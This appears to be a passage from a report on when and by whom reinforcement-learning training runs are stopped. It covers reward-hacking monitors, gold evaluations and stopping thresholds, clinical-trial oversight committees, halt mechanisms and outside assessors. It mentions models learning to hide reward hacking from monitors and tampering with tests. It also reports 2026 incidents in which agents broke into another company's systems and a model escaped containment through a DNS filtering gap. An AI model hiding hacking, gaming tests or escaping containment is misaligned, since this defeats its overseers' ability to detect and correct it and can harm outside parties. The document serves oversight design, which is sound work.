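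The risk may be greatest for a monitor that looks for deliberate cheating. Deng and colleagues, citing Baker and others, warn that adding such a monitor to the reward can teach a model to hide its hacking instead of stopping.

The amount of pressure depends on how the developer uses the signal. A penalty affects every update, so in a run of 200 steps with 512 answers per step, as in the counseling experiment, it would affect the scores of about 100,000 answers. A signal that only prompts the developer to look more closely does not enter the updates, but some pressure remains if the developer repeatedly drops set-ups that raise alarms, because those that remain may include some whose hacking the signal cannot detect. Deng and colleagues sensibly measured hacking in real runs after choosing their problem orders with a simulator. A developer who wants to penalize one warning sign should keep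 another out of the reward.

### Deciding when to buy a gold evaluation

False alarms do much less harm when an alarm triggers a gold evaluation instead of stopping the run, so the developer can set the alarm to be sensitive. Suppose a signal raises a false alarm at 10 percent of checks, independently each time. Stopping at the first alarm would end 65 percent of healthy runs within ten checks, whereas running a gold evaluation at each alarm would add an average of one evaluation over the same period.

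Karwowski and colleagues suggest that their theorem could similarly be used to check when a developer needs more information about the true reward. The developer would then collect gold labels when the proxy gain per unit of distance fell, and a wrong guess about the angle would matter less.

The gold evaluations still need a limit on false stops. Suppose the developer accepts a 5 percent total chance of a false stop and schedules two evaluations in advance, each with an allowance of 1.25 percent. The remaining 2.5 percent covers evaluations that follow alarms, starting with 1.25 percent for the first and halving each time. The thresholds for the first three evaluations after alarms are 2.24, 2.50 and 2.73 standard errors. The total chance of a false stop stays within 5 percent however many alarms there are. The graded answers must come from prompts that played no part in raising the alarm.

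Each evaluation can also be larger. In the running example, spreading 20,000 grades over ten evaluations gives a 50 percent chance of detecting the decline at d = 7. Spreading them over four allows 2,500 answers from each checkpoint per evaluation, and an evaluation at d = 7 with the 2.24 threshold then has a 97 percent chance of detecting the decline. This advantage depends on the alarm coming at about the right time.

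The developer needs gold labels only after an alarm, to compare the current checkpoint with one saved before the signal began to change. If the gold evaluation shows a decline, the developer stops the run and rolls back. If it does not, training can continue, but someone should first read the answers that caused the alarm. Confirming that the model is tampering with its tests is also a gold judgment, even if the average score has not fallen. The developer can then count cases of tampering and stop the run on that basis.

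The two scheduled evaluations should go ahead even if no alarm occurs. A forecast such as SimHack's can help schedule the first before hacking is likely to dominate. The second should come near the planned end of training, when any undetected decline would be largest.

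## Who should have the authority to stop

When a gold evaluation crosses a stopping boundary, somebody still has to end the run. The team training the model may have spent months preparing for the run and can usually think of a reason to wait for one more evaluation. Clinical trial investigators face the same temptation, so since the 1960s, people who do not run the trial have reviewed interim results in many trials.

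### How clinical trials divide the task

In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health recommended that a formal committee review the accumulating data in clinical trials. *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001), a draft by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that someone had to check these data to protect patients, but people closely involved in designing and running a trial might not judge the data objectively. The FDA issued final guidance in 2006. That guidance remained current in July 2026, when the FDA still listed its proposed replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), as a draft.

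The 2024 draft divides the work as follows:

1. The sponsor, often a drug company, takes responsibility for the trial and sets up the data monitoring committee.
2. An independent statistician, who is not a committee member, prepares the interim results and presents them in a closed session.
3. The committee, which includes doctors and a statistician of its own, compares the treatment groups and recommends that the sponsor continue, change, suspend or stop the trial.
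4. The sponsor accepts or rejects the recommendation.

The committee therefore has little formal power. The sponsor or its steering committee generally appoints the members, and the sponsor usually picks the chair too, according to the 2001 draft. Members may accept payment for their committee work, but the FDA advises against any other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also advises against choosing people with strong views about the treatment. FDA regulations require a committee only for emergency research in which some patients cannot consent. The FDA strongly recommends one for other trials that put patients at risk of death or serious harm.

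In practice the committee's advice can be very influential, as it was in the arrhythmia trial. The FDA can ask for the committee's records, and a sponsor that ends a trial for safety reasons must tell the agency promptly. The FDA can also halt a drug trial by placing it on clinical hold. An AI developer that copied only the committee would get its advice without a regulator's oversight.

The FDA doubts that a committee is useful in a trial that enrolls patients quickly and follows them briefly, because the trial may be over before the committee can meet. If safety requires a committee anyway, the sponsor can build in pauses, for example before raising the dose. A training run that lasts a few days has the same problem. The developer could schedule a pause for the monitors to review the results before giving the model new tools or access to other computer systems.

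### Who should see the gold results

In a trial, the sponsor and investigators normally do not see interim comparisons between treatments. The FDA warned in 2001 that investigators who knew of an early trend might recruit different patients or monitor them differently. Organizers who have not seen the interim results can also change the trial in response to outside evidence without being suspected of reacting to those results. According to the 2024 draft, labeling the groups A and B is not enough, because even coded results can be informative.

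A training team that sees gold results can tune its later choices toward them. The monitors can limit this by telling the team only whether to stop. Suppose they use the same 1,000 gold prompts for five successive runs with up to ten looks each. Each run can stop at any of the ten looks or continue to the end, which gives 11 possible outcomes per run and 11⁵, or 161,051, for all five. If the team learns nothing else about the gold set, its next model can depend on those prompts in at most 161,051 ways.

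The earlier formula for comparing K checkpoints then applies, with K equal to 161,051. At 95 percent confidence, the next model's measured score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.089 of its true score. If the team had seen all 50 scores to three decimal places, the same formula would give a nearly useless margin of 0.42. Such bounds are pessimistic, but the monitors give up almost nothing to get this protection.

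The monitors should share some information with the team, which needs to know what went wrong before it can repair the reward. During the run, the team can watch the proxy reward, the KL divergence and a separate development set. After a stop, the monitors can give the team the failed answers and remove those prompts from the gold set. The sponsor of a clinical trial has less need to learn from failures midway, because it is testing a finished treatment.

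The people or models grading the answers should see neither the overall trend nor which checkpoint wrote each answer. In clinical trials, a separate committee may similarly decide whether a patient really had a heart attack, for example, without knowing which treatment the patient received.

Somebody must also be able to change the stopping rule when new evidence appears. The FDA recommends that the sponsor or steering committee propose changes prompted by outside evidence, because the monitoring committee already knows how the trial is going. If a model in another run with the same reward starts exploiting its tests, the training team could likewise propose a stricter boundary before it learns the current run's gold scores. A company with three researchers may be unable to separate these roles, but it can have software calculate the gold scores and show only whether to stop.

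### Comparing four holders of the authority

The authority to stop a run could belong to the training team, an automatic rule, a separate group within the company or an outside body. How readily people stop depends partly on who bears the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of stopping a sound run, H the harm from continuing a faulty one, and p the probability that the run is faulty. Stopping has the lower expected cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

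p > C / (C + H)

If C is 1 and H is 9, the run should stop once p exceeds 10 percent. A developer that bears the full loss from a false stop but only 1 of the 9 units of harm would stop too late, once p exceeded 50 percent. An outside body that bears only 0.1 of the loss from a false stop but takes the blame for all the harm would stop too early, at about 1 percent.

When a model's answers get worse before release, the developer bears nearly all the loss, so it has good reason to choose a sensible threshold and outsiders have little need to intervene. This changes when a model in training can harm other people, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

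| Holder | Incentive | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | Wants the run to succeed | Minutes to hours | Knows the run and its reward best | To its own managers |
| Automatic rule | No stake in the result | Seconds after a result arrives | Limited to what it measures | Rests with whoever approved the rule |
| Separate internal group | Less attached to the run, but has the same employer | Hours to days | Good, if it can examine checkpoints | To executives or the board |
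| Outside body | Depends on who selects and pays it | Days or longer, unless it works on site | Depends on the access it gets | To the public or a regulator, if it can publish |

The training team's knowledge is useful mainly for diagnosis, because its members can recognize a broken grader or a corrupted set of prompts sooner than anyone else. But they are also the people most likely to explain away a real decline, the problem that led clinical trial designers to use separate committees.

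An automatic rule avoids this temptation but cannot check whether its data are reliable. It would have stopped the arrhythmia trial in September 1988 based on incomplete death counts. It is safer to let software pause a run, which the developer can easily undo, than to let it end one permanently.

Such pauses add little time to a healthy run on average. Suppose the running example covers one unit of distance per day, and a separate group takes a day to review the result at each pause. A healthy run has a 5 percent chance of crossing the ten-look boundary, so pauses would add an average of 0.05 days, or 72 minutes, to a ten-day run. If the run continued during the review, a model that crossed the boundary at d = 7 would reach d = 8 before the group decided. It would then have 75 percent of the peak gain instead of 87 percent, and the developer would have to roll back further.

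### Halt powers inside AI companies

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can halt expensive training when it judges the danger serious enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that the pauses were very costly and delayed its research.

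A second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI itself made both decisions to pause, in response to security risks rather than a measured fall in gold reward.

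In August, OpenAI described a procedure that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. When monitoring software flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company aims to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the whole process could take about an hour. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

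By November, OpenAI had built a faster mechanism. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that each job needs authorization when it requests output from a model, and that the system refuses requests from jobs on its stop list. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored authorizations. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests by default.

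Reinforcement learning trains on new answers from the model, so a job that cannot get them soon runs out of training data. Depending on the risk, monitoring models can issue an alert or pause a job themselves, which combines an automatic rule with human review. Declines in quality do not require such a fast response. Even test tampering takes many training steps to spread, so frequent evaluations would help more than a faster way to pause training. But a developer that can already pause jobs automatically could also let a gold stopping rule trigger the pause.

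Stronger rules for resuming training are also emerging. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, as a goal to work toward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

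OpenAI also has a separate internal group, the Safety and Security Committee. When the company made it an oversight committee of the board in 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the committee could delay model launches over safety concerns. That power may come too late to affect training, because a model can do damage during its training run and finish the run before anyone proposes a launch.

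Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit should also be accountable for decisions to restart training. It says the commitments that state attorneys general obtained when the company restructured cover decisions such as how quickly to resume training after fixing only part of a problem. The group sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight. It is a critic with a position to defend, but its distinction between launching a model and resuming training is useful, because a committee could control the launch and still have no say over whether training resumes.

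### What outside assessors can do

Outside assessors gained much better access to AI companies during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

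An important difference between METR and a bank examiner is that the examiner works for a regulator that can issue binding orders. METR can examine Anthropic's work and report on it, but it cannot issue such orders.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms give these organizations ways to investigate and report, not the power to stop a run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions in some detail:

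- Its staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get any further access they request.
- Transluce takes no payment, and it controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full report without redactions.

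The last provision gives Transluce some indirect influence. If its staff found that a training run was dangerous, they could tell the committee, which could press the company to act. A data monitoring committee has a similar relationship with a trial's sponsor, but it reviews results on a schedule and recommends each time whether to continue. A six-week assessment may end after the training it examined is over.

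METR's assignment at OpenAI comes closest to monitoring a run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits and can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring alerts. It could use the same material to advise on whether to continue a run, if OpenAI asked it to do so at each check.

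Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if it has independent evidence or a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can say so, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

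Critics think these arrangements are too weak. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but AI safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought OpenAI had not kept the promise, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

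Goodfire's financial independence is also uncertain. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He considers Goodfire's work close to contracting because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Under the FDA's standard for trial committees, a possible sale of that size would be a serious conflict of interest. OpenAI's protocols do provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

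### What the law requires

Neither California's frontier AI law, SB 53, nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to give an outside body the power to stop a training run. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The EU Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power applies mainly to models on the market.

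OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both laws, applies to models it has deployed externally and to some internal use, where a model might circumvent oversight. An ordinary mid-run checkpoint is largely outside that scope. Worse medical or legal answers would also rarely be a catastrophic risk, so a developer could let gold reward fall for weeks without breaking either law.

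Assessment may become mandatory later. OpenAI has called for national safety requirements and supports two California bills on outside assessment: SB 813, which covers the institutions needed for it, and AB 1405, which covers standards for AI auditors. These proposals would make outside review more reliable, but an auditor who can certify a company's practices does not automatically have the authority to halt its training.

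### The case against outside authority

An outside body can hold authority over a run even if it needs a day to assemble, because the company's software can pause the job within seconds and the outside body can decide later whether it may resume. Without that automatic pause, the body would be too slow to contain a model that is already attacking another company's systems. With it, a slow decision leaves the developer's hardware idle rather than exposing other people to harm. Idle hardware could still be expensive for a frontier run, so the outside body needs a deadline, such as two working days, after which the decision passes to a named person on the board.

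Developers also have secrets to protect. The State of AI, a commentary site, notes that a working cyberattack is more likely to leak with each additional party that holds it. It adds that there is no agreed method for evaluating capabilities and no body to accredit assessors, and that standards take years to write while new models appear every few weeks. But it points out that the criteria auditors now use to judge companies' data security also had to be written.

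The 2026 assessments suggest that secrecy is manageable. Transluce's staff will work on site with equipment that OpenAI provides. METR stated that the four companies in its pilot had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. Both cases involve small, trusted groups that the companies accepted voluntarily, so they are weaker evidence about a regulator that every developer would have to admit.

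A company may also want time to repair a weakness before the public hears about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI includes this among its principles for outside assessors. Delaying publication for this reason is reasonable, but the people who can stop the run should learn of the problem immediately.

The hardest objection to answer is that an outside body may stop runs that should continue. A body that loses little from a stop has reason to stop runs too often, and an assessor who understands the run poorly will make more mistakes. A numerical rule fixed in advance removes much of the body's discretion. The body can still pause a run for a reason the rule does not cover, but the charter could require it to explain the pause in writing and reconsider within a set time.

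Letting companies choose the assessors creates the opposite bias, because an assessor who stops too many runs may not be chosen again. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a frontier developer's proposal for regulation, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. A government team could assess them all, possibly faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Its staff would still need the technical skill to judge a training run. On balance, the case for outside authority is strong when a run could harm people outside the company, but weak for ordinary declines in quality.

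### What a charter should fix in advance

Trial committees work under a written charter. The FDA recommends that every member agree to it before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the trial enrolls anyone. At a minimum, it should cover the meeting schedule, the planned analyses, who may see the results, how many members must attend, and how the sponsor can replace members or disband the committee. The committee should not redesign the trial after seeing the results. A training charter needs similar provisions, which the running example illustrates.

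| Question | Possible provision |
|---|---|
| What triggers a pause? | At any of ten looks, a fall of 2.57 standard errors, based on 1,000 new answers from each checkpoint |
| Who pauses the run? | Software, immediately and without approval |
| Who may override the rule? | One named executive outside the training team, for reasons listed in advance, such as a grading fault |
| What goes on record? | The result, the decision, the reasons and the executive's name |
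| Who approves a restart? | The separate internal group, plus an outside assessor if the run could harm people outside the company |
| Who can change the charter or remove a monitor? | A board committee, with written reasons |

The charter needs to define an override precisely, because even an informal request to repeat an evaluation can change the rule's error rates. In the running example, the rule has a 50 percent chance of stopping the run at d = 7. If the team repeats every evaluation that crosses the boundary and stops only if the repeat crosses it too, that chance drops to 25 percent, even though nobody has officially overridden the rule. If the charter allows repeat evaluations, the developer should include them when calculating the error rates.

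The executive should write down the reason for an override before seeing any further gold results. A mistranslated set of prompts or a change in the judge model is a good reason, and other people can check it. Expecting the score to recover is a good reason only if the developer has seen similar runs recover. The board committee and any outside assessor should receive the written reason before training resumes.

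A reviewer can also use the records to test whether a company's overrides are honest. Suppose a company completes 100 independent runs under the ten-look rule and dismisses 12 stops as false alarms. Even if every run had been healthy, the rule would stop only about five of them on average, and the chance of it stopping 12 or more would be below 1 in 200. The reviewer would have good reason to think that some of the dismissed declines were real, or that the evaluations were noisier than the company believed.

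The requirements for a restart should depend on why the run stopped. After an ordinary decline, the training team can propose a checkpoint and a repaired reward, and the internal group can check the checkpoint on new prompts. If the model learned to tamper with its tests, the group should also search earlier checkpoints for the same behavior. If the model harmed or could have harmed outsiders, the developer should have to show that it has closed the route the model used and that the halt system works. The training team should not give final approval in any of these cases.

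The charter should also protect the monitors, because a developer that can dismiss them after an unwelcome recommendation still holds the authority to stop. In its draft, the FDA asks that the charter include procedures for telling the agency when and why the sponsor adds or removes members or disbands a committee. AI developers have no such agency to inform, so they could give their reasons to the board committee and let the departing monitor publish a reply.
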